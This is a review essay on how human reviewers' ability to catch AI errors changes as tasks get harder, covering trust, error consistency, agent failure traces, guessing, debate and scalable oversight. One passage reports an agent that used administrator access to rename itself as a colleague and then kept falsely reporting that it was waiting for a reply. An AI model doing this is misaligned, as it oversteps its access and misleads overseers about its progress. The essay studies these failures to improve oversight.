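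GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) but lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379), where Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest (0.392). The researchers' explanation is that more capable models can induce false confidence. People who see a model succeed expect more of it elsewhere, so they doubt its wrong answers less. For example, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which positions three soccer players held after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical puzzle.

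The evidence for this reversal is fairly weak. At the 99% threshold, the score almost entirely measures how much people doubt wrong answers. On average, they gave those answers a little over a 60% chance of being right, whichever model produced them, and the best and worst scores differ by only 0.013. These beliefs are also BERT's estimates, since participants in the main survey did not judge GPT-4 or Alpaca by name. Dividing by the best possible score also removes any credit for making fewer errors, so the result means only that people would be slightly worse at doubting GPT-4 when it was wrong, not that it would do more harm overall. All eight models are also several generations old.

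### Whether errors on easy tasks cost more trust

If people expect tasks that are easy for them to be easy for an AI, a mistake on a simple task should damage their trust more than a mistake on a hard one. Anthis and colleagues tested this in their experiment on a diagram-drawing tool. The diagrams had between three and seven boxes, either in a simple chain or with one complication, such as a fork. For each of ten diagrams, participants saw a sketch and a written prompt and predicted whether the tool would succeed, earning 10 cents for each correct prediction.

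The researchers placed the tool's one, three or five errors on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. They showed the diagrams roughly from easiest to hardest or the reverse, which made the pattern easier to notice. Participants then saw a summary of the tool's performance before they bid to use it on new diagrams. For each new diagram, the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think using the tool is worth. Participants did not find out how their own attempts had gone until the end, so they could not learn from them during the task.

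Participants bid less after seeing more errors, but whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, and the gap did not widen with more errors. Two other results suggest that placement might matter a little. On a questionnaire, participants expected AI to be less useful after errors on easy diagrams than after errors on hard ones. And among those who saw five errors, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less if the errors were on easy diagrams.

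To explain the result, Anthis and colleagues distinguish two properties of the frontier between what an AI can and can't do. *Alignment* is how well the frontier matches what a user expected, and *clarity* is how certain the user is about where it lies. People readily rely on a calculator, though it is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do. In the diagram experiment, errors on easy tasks were less aligned with expectations than errors on hard tasks, but both patterns were about equally clear. If people mainly care about clarity, they would bid about the same in both cases. The researchers did not vary clarity, so this remains a hypothesis. They propose testing it with errors that depend on something less noticeable, such as unusual characters in the labels.

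Another possible explanation is that participants learned exactly where the tool failed. The new diagrams included two easy ones, four medium ones and two hard ones. Someone who had learned that the tool fails on easy diagrams should bid less on those and more on the hard ones, and someone who had learned that it fails on hard diagrams should do the reverse. Their average bids could then be the same, even though both had an accurate mental model.

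Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found a clearer effect. Participants searched for targets with an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. The second experiment also varied whether the aid missed targets or gave false alarms, and compared errors on difficult trials alone with errors on both easy and difficult trials. In both experiments, participants who saw errors on easy trials trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials. They also became more willing to report a target, and performed worse overall.

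In the first of these experiments, participants whose aid missed easy targets carried their distrust over to difficult trials, although all its misses were on easy ones. They wrongly generalised from its errors and rejected its help where it was most reliable.

Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, also found that perceived accuracy depends on which items the errors fall on. Participants read 30 sentences describing a laptop or a jacket and judged whether the label on each was correct. Each of the three sets of labels had eight errors, so all were 73% accurate. On average, people estimated the accuracy at 66% when the errors were on sentences that were easy to classify, 73% when they were on difficult sentences, and 78% when they were on sentences that could equally well describe either product.

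Participants had no answer key, and they often gave the labels the benefit of the doubt. They accepted 67% of the labels on ambiguous sentences and 21% of those on easy sentences, although only two of the ten labels in each set were right. They may have rated the labels with errors on ambiguous sentences more highly because they missed the errors, not because they forgave them.

How visible the errors were probably explains part of the disagreement between the experiments. In the diagram experiment, participants saw a summary of every error, so easy and hard errors were equally visible. But visibility can't explain all of it, because Dreyfuss and Raux also told participants whether each answer was right, and still found that failures on easy tasks lowered participants' opinion of the AI more. They found something similar with a real parenting chatbot. Parents who saw it misunderstand questions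 in ways no sensible person would were less willing to keep using it than parents who saw more reasonable misunderstandings (39% against 49%). Other parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally useless.

The remaining disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Before rounding, the bids for the diagram tool differed by 1 to 1.5 cents. With a 50-cent reward, that implies a difference of 2 to 3 percentage points in the expected chance of success, in the same direction as the 5 points for ChatGPT. An experiment designed to detect differences of about 5 cents could easily miss a difference that small. People's options also differed. Someone who distrusted the target-detection aid could rely on their own eyes, whereas someone who distrusted the diagram tool could only give up a chance of the reward.

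The main danger for a reviewer may be the errors she does not notice. If the paralegal catches the assistant misreading a plain date, she will probably trust it less on everything. But she counts the errors she misses as successes, so her trust would rise each time the assistant overlooked an amendment and she didn't notice.

### Unfamiliar cases and the missing direct test

*You'd Better Stop!* is about how people rely on machine-learning models under *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs differs from the training data but the rule connecting an input to its right answer stays the same. He, Bharos and Gadiraju, in *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems*, point out that models often perform differently on unfamiliar data, so feedback about their performance on one dataset becomes unreliable. The paralegal's records have this flaw because their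 error rate describes only residential leases.

Explanations may not make up for the lack of reliable feedback. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) found that interactive explanations made an AI's help seem more useful to people, but led to limited improvement in their performance and may have reinforced their biases.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people get no feedback on a model's performance, their reliance on it depends on how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. Those will mostly be cases they find easy. A reviewer who judges an AI this way will base her trust on easy cases and then apply it to hard ones, where she is less able to judge the answer herself.

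Unfamiliar cases are not always harder. A residential lease from another country might cause the assistant to make errors because its headings are unusual, even though its contents are simple. A commercial lease is both unfamiliar and hard, so an experiment that tests only unfamiliarity covers only part of the paralegal's problem.

General research on learning gives some reason for pessimism about transfer. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, notes that laboratory studies have had limited success in showing that people transfer what they learn from one task to another. A common explanation is that people learn the surface features of a problem and miss its underlying structure. "Bad scans cause errors" is a surface rule that is much less useful on the commercial leases. "The assistant gets things wrong when it can't see all the relevant text" would cover both a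 smudged page and an overlooked amendment, but the paralegal can review the residential leases without learning this more general rule.

No published experiment seems to have taught people an AI's errors on easy tasks and then tested whether they could find its errors on hard ones. The relevant research is spread over several fields, so one may exist under another name. Dreyfuss and Raux come closest. Some of their participants saw a result on an easy problem and then judged the AI's chances on a hard one, but they saw only one result, not a pattern of errors, and they estimated a probability without looking for mistakes in the AI's work. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson showed that errors on easy trials change people's trust on difficult ones, but trust is different from the ability to tell which answers are wrong. Anthis and colleagues did give people a pattern to learn, but the diagrams in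 both phases covered a similar range of difficulty. They list whether error patterns transfer from one kind of task to another as a question for future research.

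## How AI errors change in kind as tasks get harder

Harder tasks can make an AI's usual errors more common, and they can also bring different errors. For example, the assistant might give a different answer each time it reads the same lease, or make an early mistake that affects the rest of a long file. If only the usual errors became more common, the paralegal could keep her old rules and apply them more often. How much of her experience stays useful depends partly on which of these changes occur.

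### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Statisticians split error into two parts. *Bias* is the part that stays the same when an AI repeats a task, and *variance* is the part that changes from one try to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this split to study how language models fail. They run the same model on the same question many times and calculate

error = bias² + variance

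error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

An error-incoherence of 0 means that the model makes the same error every time, and 1 means that its errors follow no consistent direction.

Suppose three commercial leases each have a notice period of six months, and the assistant reads each lease four times. Measuring error as the average squared distance from six gives these figures:

| Lease | Answers (months) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
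|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| B | 3, 9, 3, 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 6 | 5.06 | 1.69 | 6.75 | 25% |

The total error is the same on leases A and B, but on lease A the assistant always makes the same mistake, perhaps because it reads the original clause and overlooks an amendment. On lease B its answer is too low half the time and too high the other half. For a whole set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. The same calculation gives 43% for these three leases. Most of their questions were multiple choice, so they used versions of the formula that work with probabilities.

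### Longer reasoning makes errors less consistent

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and SWE-bench, in which AI agents fix real software problems and automated tests score the result.

Error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer on average, and on SWE-bench it rose with the number of actions the agent took. The models were also less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longer, so reasoning length is a rough measure of how difficult a question is for the model.

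Difficulty is only part of the explanation. For each question, the researchers also compared runs longer than the median with shorter ones. The longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence, even though accuracy was about the same in both halves. The direction of causation is less clear. Long reasoning may give random variation more chances to build up, but a run may also be long because something has already gone wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

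The length of a run is therefore a better cue to errors when a reviewer compares different tasks than when she compares attempts at the same task. The model tends to make more errors on tasks where it reasons for longer, but an unusually long attempt at a given task was about as likely to be right as a short one.

Among the Qwen3 models in the study, which had up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more accurate on MMLU at every level of difficulty. Their errors were more consistent on the easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, although Hägele and colleagues describe the second trend as noisy. As the models grew, bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones, so variance made up more of the error that remained on those questions. The models are now a few generations old, and the comparison of sizes covers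 a single family, so it is weak evidence about today's best models.

Error-incoherence is also a share of all errors, so it can rise while consistent errors become more common. Suppose the assistant gets 50 in 1,000 residential leases wrong, and 20% of those errors are inconsistent. It gets 300 in 1,000 commercial leases wrong, and 60% of those errors are inconsistent. Consistent errors rise from 40 to 120, so the paralegal has more to learn. But even if she learned a rule for every consistent error, her rules would cover 40% of the errors on commercial leases, compared with 80% on residential leases.

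### Learning a rule or asking again

A reviewer can learn a rule for catching a consistent error. If the assistant always reports the original notice period when an amendment has changed it, the paralegal can look for an amendment every time. The paralegal has no such rule to learn if the assistant gets the notice period wrong at random. Similarly, workers in Bansal and colleagues' game barely improved in the version where Marvin also erred outside the pattern.

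However, error-incoherence is only a rough guide to what a reviewer can learn. It measures whether a model repeats its answer to the same question, whereas she needs errors on different tasks to have some visible feature in common. The assistant might misread an oddly worded clause the same way on every run, but learning that error would be useless if the wording never came up again. In contrast, the assistant's answers about lease B varied between runs but were always wrong. If this happened on every lease with a side letter, she could learn to distrust its answers on those leases without knowing which wrong answer to expect.

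One advantage of inconsistent errors is that asking again can expose them. Suppose the assistant gets 300 of 1,000 commercial leases wrong, and the firm runs every lease twice. If it makes the same mistakes both times, the two runs agree on everything and the second reveals no errors. Now suppose it is right half the time on 600 leases and always right on the other 400, and never gives the same wrong answer twice. It still gets about 300 wrong on the first run, but the two runs disagree on about 450 leases. These include all the leases it got wrong on the first run and about 150 it got right. The paralegal could find every error in the first run by checking those 450, without knowing where the assistant tends to fail.

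Hägele and colleagues tested a related method, averaging o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions over up to 32 runs. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs, while bias stayed the same. If the firm did this, most of the errors left for the paralegal would be consistent ones, which she has a better chance of learning. The method is less useful once an AI takes actions, because an agent that has sent a tenant the wrong notice can't take it back and average it with other attempts.

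Harder tasks don't always make errors less consistent. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 language models problems from a graduate economics exam, in five rounds. Adding a red herring cut accuracy from 55% to 44%, but the models changed their answers about as rarely as before. On a scale where 1 means the same answer in all five rounds, stability was 0.860 without the red herring and 0.867 with it. These scores combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show directly how stable the wrong ones were. Still, they suggest that asking again would fail to expose many of the extra errors.

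Commercial leases also contain red herrings, because the original clause often stays in the file after an amendment replaces it. If the assistant relies on the old clause every time, a second run will agree with the first and could make the paralegal more confident in a wrong answer. Asking again is therefore more likely to help if the assistant loses track of details in a long file than if something in the file misleads it.

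### Errors that enter early and surface late

Long tasks also change where errors begin. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and looked for the earliest fault that led to each failure. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible result was 67% of the run. In 37 of the 88 runs that people had also labeled, the earliest fault came before the step they had marked as the decisive mistake, although the two definitions differ somewhat.

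Most of the faults were wrong decisions or fabrications. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, a *decision* fault is a wrong choice by an agent that had adequate information, and a *fabrication* is a claim about something the agent never observed. Misreading or dropping information it was given is a separate category. The paralegal's usual check, comparing each figure with the cited page, works well against misreadings. It would miss a decision at the start of the job to ignore a schedule that changes the rent, because every figure on the form would still match its cited page.

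In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Someone who read only the later reports would probably see an ordinary delay and conclude that Alex was slow to answer.

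Reviewers who have time to read the record of a run can find useful evidence in it. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the faulty information. A reviewer who sees that an agent noticed a problem should not assume that the agent fixed it.

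In 26 of 58 runs by one type of team, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software, rather than any agent, produced the final answer. What a reviewer had learned about the model's reasoning would not help her predict that kind of error.

Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs, with high confidence in fewer than half of its records. Wang and colleagues also studied only failures and did not grade the tasks by difficulty, so their results can't show how the mix of agents' errors changes as tasks get harder. Decision faults probably become a larger share, since a longer task requires more decisions and each one affects more of the later work.

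An AI may also correctly solve a hard problem that isn't the one the user meant. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, can in Mowshowitz's opinion solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted (*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). A reviewer who checks only the working of such an answer would find nothing wrong with it.

Omissions are hard to catch for a similar reason. A reviewer can confirm every statement in an answer and still miss what it leaves out. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, found that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one coding test because it more often left out key facts. The model still scored 2 points higher on the firm's overall index.

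Wrong answers may also become more persuasive. A 2024 study found that training language models on human approval made their wrong answers more convincing to the people evaluating them.

### Easy tasks that models still get wrong

In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested AI on 544 questions that are simple for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

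The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. Even a small error rate adds up over several answers. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

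All five models scored 100% on *Humanity's First Exam* when one correct answer in several tries was enough. Their errors were therefore mostly inconsistent, which seems to conflict with the finding in *The Hot Mess of AI* that larger models' errors on easy questions become more consistent. But the two studies define "easy" differently. That paper graded questions by how long a model reasoned about them, while the exam uses questions that are easy for people. The exam's questions were also developed from ones that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. This selection makes errors look more common than they are on simple questions in general, and favours questions that models get wrong only some of the time.

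A reviewer who tries one of these questions and sees a right answer learns little about the next attempt, and has little reason to check because the task looks trivial. The type of task is a better guide, because 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception. Extra reasoning also improved the models' answers much less on those questions than on text. A reviewer who had learned from written work that longer reasoning helps the assistant would be wrong to expect the same improvement on a floor plan.

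OpenAI's research agents are similarly uneven on professional work. They needed help or failed on 21% of tasks when monitoring training runs and 75% when writing code for serving models. A reviewer who moved from the first kind of work to the second would see this increase even if the new tasks took no longer.

The relation between task length and success also changes quickly. EconoTimes reports that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better agents may not explain all of the improvement. Either way, a reviewer who still relied in October on what they had learned in March would have overestimated the risk of failure on a three-hour task.

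### What models do when they don't know

Models also differ in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis asks them factual questions on many topics and measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, the firm measured 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

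The guessing rate affects what a reviewer sees when the questions get harder. Suppose that two models each know the answers to 90 of 100 easy questions and 40 of 100 hard ones. One guesses on 4% of the questions it can't answer and the other on 59%. If those rates stay the same at both levels of difficulty, the results are:

| | Model that guesses 4% of the time | Model that guesses 59% of the time |
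|---|---|---|
| Easy questions left unanswered | 9.6 | 4.1 |
| Easy questions answered wrongly | 0.4 | 5.9 |
| Hard questions left unanswered | 57.6 | 24.6 |
| Hard questions answered wrongly | 2.4 | 35.4 |
| Share of answers to hard questions that are wrong | 6% | 47% |

The first model leaves more than half of the questions unanswered, so the reviewer can easily see that the work has become harder, and she can trust most of the answers it does give. The second model still answers most of the questions, but nearly half of its answers are wrong. A reviewer who had learned from the first model that an answer is usually correct would be badly misled by the second.

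This can happen even when a firm moves to a better model from the same company. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, 10 points more than Argon. But it also guessed more often, so it gave about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with about 2 for Argon. After a similar upgrade to her assistant, the paralegal would see fewer blank fields and more correct ones, but she would have to look harder for the extra errors among them.

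## How well people detect AI errors as tasks get harder

A reviewer who opens an output containing an error still has to recognise the error. In the worked example, it was only an assumption that the paralegal's check catches fewer errors in commercial leases. Several experiments have measured how often people notice wrong answers to hard questions, and tested whether explanations, research time or a second AI help.

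### People notice difficulty but don't reject more answers

Zhou and colleagues tested 32 language models from 2020 to 2023 on five kinds of task, then asked people to judge the answers. For each kind of task, they chose a measure of difficulty that matched how hard people expected an item to be.

| Task | What the model had to do | Measure of difficulty | Range where errors were rare and people caught them |
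|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries | Easy sums only |
| Anagram | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters | A wider range |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | How little known the city is | None |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human ratings | None |
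| Transforms | Rearrange information, such as a schedule or a list of drugs | Length of the text and amount of change | None |

The researchers ran two human studies. The first produced the expectations behind their 0-to-100 difficulty scale. In the second, participants saw a question with a model's output and classed the output as correct, incorrect or avoidant (meaning the model had not really answered), or said they were unsure.

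The models made more errors on hard items, so participants could have used difficulty as a cue that an answer might be wrong. They recognised the hard items but did not reject more of the answers to them, and they often judged wrong answers to be correct.

A constant rejection rate works less well as errors become more common. Suppose a reviewer rejects 20 of every 100 answers. If 10 of 100 easy answers are wrong, she could catch all 10. If 60 of 100 hard answers are wrong, she will miss at least 40, even if every answer she rejects is wrong.

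Zhou and colleagues also looked for ranges of difficulty where people could safely rely on a model because it rarely erred and people noticed when it did. They found such ranges only for easy additions and a larger set of anagrams, which are both simple to check. Elsewhere, most models got even some easy items wrong, and people missed too many of the errors. The main exception among the models was GPT-4, which was almost always right on the easier science questions.

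The researchers use the term *difficulty concordance* for how closely a model's successes follow the difficulty of items for humans. A model with perfect concordance gets every item right up to some level of difficulty and every item wrong beyond it, so a reviewer would only have to learn where that level is. A more accurate model can have lower concordance. For example, a model that gets 80% of items right at every level is more accurate than one that gets all of the easier half right and all of the harder half wrong, but difficulty doesn't help a reviewer find its errors. Models trained to follow instructions were more accurate than the raw versions but had lower concordance.

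Most participants were not experts in the subjects, and the models are now outdated. None of the models used tools or long reasoning, and current models differ widely in how often they guess. The finding about people may be less dated, but no later study seems to have repeated the judging experiment with newer models.

In *Human-Aligned Bench* (2025), models became less accurate on text reasoning as questions got harder for people, but their accuracy on visual reasoning was roughly level or irregular. Their wrong answers on harder questions were also more often the ones that people tend to choose. If this is true more generally, errors on hard tasks will be difficult to notice partly because the reviewer might have made the same mistake.

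### Hard to do but easy to check

Researchers can use mazes to vary how hard a task is to do separately from how hard the answer is to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked 340 people which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Half the participants saw only the suggestion, while the other half also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

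When people saw only the AI's suggestion, they accepted wrong answers more often as the mazes got harder. Highlighting the path made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance on the AI on large ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this as a choice about effort, because following a highlighted path takes only a little less work than solving a small maze but much less than solving a large one.

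Their later experiments support this account. Overreliance fell more when the AI's explanation was easier to check. For example, a highlighted path is easier to follow than written directions such as "left, up, right". People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being correct. Therefore, people could have found some of the errors they miss on hard tasks, but did not think checking was worth the effort.

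Anyone who followed the path in the maze explanations would find the error. A commercial lease is hard to check as well as to read, because the paralegal's assistant gives no sign when it overlooks an amendment. The assistant could make the lease easier to check by listing every document in the file and what it took from each one. The paralegal could then see that it had taken nothing from the amendment.

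A longer explanation that doesn't expose an AI's errors could make them harder to detect. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating language models' answers tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant or not credible.

### Research can increase confidence in a wrong answer

Questions in law and medicine are often hard in both ways, at least for people without training. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well non-experts could judge an AI on such questions when they knew it was usually but not always right.

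In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions covering contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave their own answer, questioned a language model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on three of the four.

Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answers.

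Each of the 192 participants had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation, and another 12 involved slips, prior knowledge or other reasons unrelated to good questioning. In the remaining 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its replies, so skilful questioning overcame about one in five of the model's wrong answers.

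Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both options. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, although their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

The second study gave people more time and access to outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions on similar subjects. They estimated how likely each option was before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading the answer and its reasoning, and after about 20 minutes of online research without AI. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group's final accuracy was 73%, compared with 74% for the others, so neither group did better than it would have by always accepting GPT-4's answer.

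On average, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened among later participants, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer. The research helped somewhat, since people's confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right, but it often failed to expose the error.

Recchia and colleagues interpret the rise as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. Gaining confidence this way is a mistake because a wrong answer can consist mostly of true claims. Suppose an answer makes five claims and has a 75% chance of being right, and a wrong answer would contain exactly one false claim. Confirming one claim at random should raise the chance to only 79%, and confirming four should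 raise it to 94%. If a wrong answer would instead contain five true claims and be wrong only because it left something out, confirming the claims should not raise the chance at all.

Confirmation bias is one possible explanation. Another is that the evidence online favoured the wrong answer for anyone who looked, whether or not they had seen GPT-4's answers. Only ten people researched the questions without seeing those answers, too few to rule out either explanation. They averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two scored higher than all 106 people in the main study.

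### When help from an AI improves people's judgement

Earlier results were more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people question an unreliable AI assistant while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from exams in many subjects, and others were about stories of around 5,000 words, too long to read in the five minutes allowed.

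| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, using the best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

People working with the model did better than the people or the model alone, which is what a reviewer should be able to achieve. But the results come from only four people per task. In each of the two groups, the researchers had excluded a fifth person who scored far higher than the others without help, because that person already had the knowledge or skill the model was supposed to provide.

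Help also made people more confident. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, slightly above their accuracy. When the researchers combined the four participants' answers, 81% of those with a combined confidence of 99% were right.

Participants said they had learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. One noticed that it could do calculus despite being poor at arithmetic, so judging its abilities by what people find difficult would have misled them. However, participants' accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work, even though they saw the correct answer after each question. They may have learned the model's weaknesses very early, or knowing them may not have helped much.

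Recchia and colleagues reanalysed these data and offered a less optimistic explanation. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. The gap was larger in a second dataset. The researchers suggest that people may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. This strategy would be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if no one detected errors in unfamiliar subjects, but it would stop working once the model knew everything the person knew.

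The evidence for this is indirect. People may have sent more messages about harder questions and got more of those questions wrong because they were harder, even if the messages helped. The pattern also did not appear on the story questions.

In a more recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about little-known developments in science and technology, with one defending a true statement and the other a false one. The share of participants who chose the true statement rose from 41% before seeing the debate to 58% afterwards. The first figure was below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the researchers had recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about each topic. When the researchers combined the votes of small groups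 and gave more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%.

Participants' confidence after reading a debate was also a useful sign of whether they were right. Among those who read debates on the question they had to answer, 61% were right overall, and 74% were right among those who were at least 75% confident. A reviewer could therefore send her less confident judgements to someone else.

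Some participants read a debate on one question and then answered a related one. Their accuracy was 51% before the debate and 58% after it, but 58% was not significantly better than guessing. The experiment therefore does not settle whether a correction on one question carries over to the next.

Debate did better than a single AI adviser, which left accuracy at about 50%. That adviser argued for the true statement only half of the time, so trusting it was no better than guessing. In the studies by Recchia and colleagues, the AI gave the answer it favoured and was right 75% of the time, so reviewers had to be right more often than that to improve on simply trusting it. An organisation that already has a fairly accurate AI needs its reviewers to meet this higher standard.

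Other studies also suggest that giving reviewers help works, but within limits. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that human judges reached 70% accuracy with debate, while AI judges with human-like profiles reached 79%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier research in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but sometimes described flaws that did not exist. It also describes tests of four oversight methods, all of which succeeded less often as the AI under review became stronger.

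Bowman, Recchia, Carro and their colleagues all used questions that most participants found hard. Their results show how much people can benefit from help on such questions, but not how quickly people get worse at finding errors as questions get harder, because none of the studies compared error detection across levels of difficulty.

### Confidence on hard questions

A reviewer also has to decide how far to trust her own judgement. In the 1970s, psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. This *hard-easy effect* appears when confidence falls more slowly than accuracy. If accuracy drops from 95% to 60% but confidence only from 90% to 75%, someone who was 5 points underconfident becomes 15 points overconfident. A paralegal with this tendency would be most likely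 to overrate her checks on the commercial leases, where they work least well.

Peter Juslin and other critics have argued that part of the effect is a statistical artefact. Researchers have often classed questions as hard because participants got them wrong, then used the same scores to measure overconfidence. If people have a 75% chance of getting any question right and always say they are 75% confident, by luck they will score 60% on some sets of ten questions and 90% on others. The low-scoring sets will look hard and show 15 points of overconfidence, while the high-scoring sets will look easy and show 15 points of underconfidence, even though everyone's confidence matched their true chance of being right. One remedy is to use one group to grade difficulty and another to measure overconfidence.

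This objection applies less to the work of Zhou and colleagues. They graded items by features such as the number of carries in an addition problem, and matched these to people's expectations of difficulty in a separate study, so a reviewer's chance mistake in judging an answer could not make an item count as hard.

A similar problem affects research on whether people can learn to judge their own ability. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gave 249 people logic questions with four options. They chose an answer, saw advice from an AI that was right on four out of six questions, and could then change their answer. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right. Those who overestimated their score followed the AI less often and averaged 45% correct, compared with 72% for those who underestimated it.

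Half of the participants then took a tutorial that asked four more questions, gave the right answers and explained any mistakes. After that, everyone answered another six questions. The table shows the results for people who took the tutorial after misjudging their first score.

| | Before the tutorial | After the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Overrated themselves: accuracy on all questions | 46% | 51% |
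| Overrated themselves: accuracy where they first disagreed with the AI | 27% | 41% |
| Underrated themselves: accuracy on all questions | 73% | 55% |
| Underrated themselves: accuracy where they first disagreed with the AI | 68% | 44% |

Both groups became better at estimating their own scores. People who had overrated themselves also seemed to use the AI better, although the gains narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. People who had underrated themselves did clearly worse. They agreed with the AI about as often as before (70% against 68%), but were worse at choosing when to agree. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made them overconfident, or that seeing the AI make mistakes may have made them less willing to take its advice.

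Chance could also explain much of this change in scores. Someone who does unusually well on six questions is more likely to have underestimated their score, and will probably do worse on the next six with or without a tutorial. The reverse is true of someone who does unusually badly. After the tutorial, both groups scored close to 57%, the average for all participants across both sets of questions. Participants who did not take the tutorial answered the same four questions without feedback. Sorting them into the same groups would show how much scores changed through chance alone.

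## How repeated success reduces checking

In the experiments on detecting errors, people had to judge the answer they received. A reviewer at work also decides whether to check an answer at all, and after hundreds of correct outputs she may check less often or less carefully. If that habit continues when she moves to harder tasks, she will be checking less where errors are much more common.

### Complacency and automation bias

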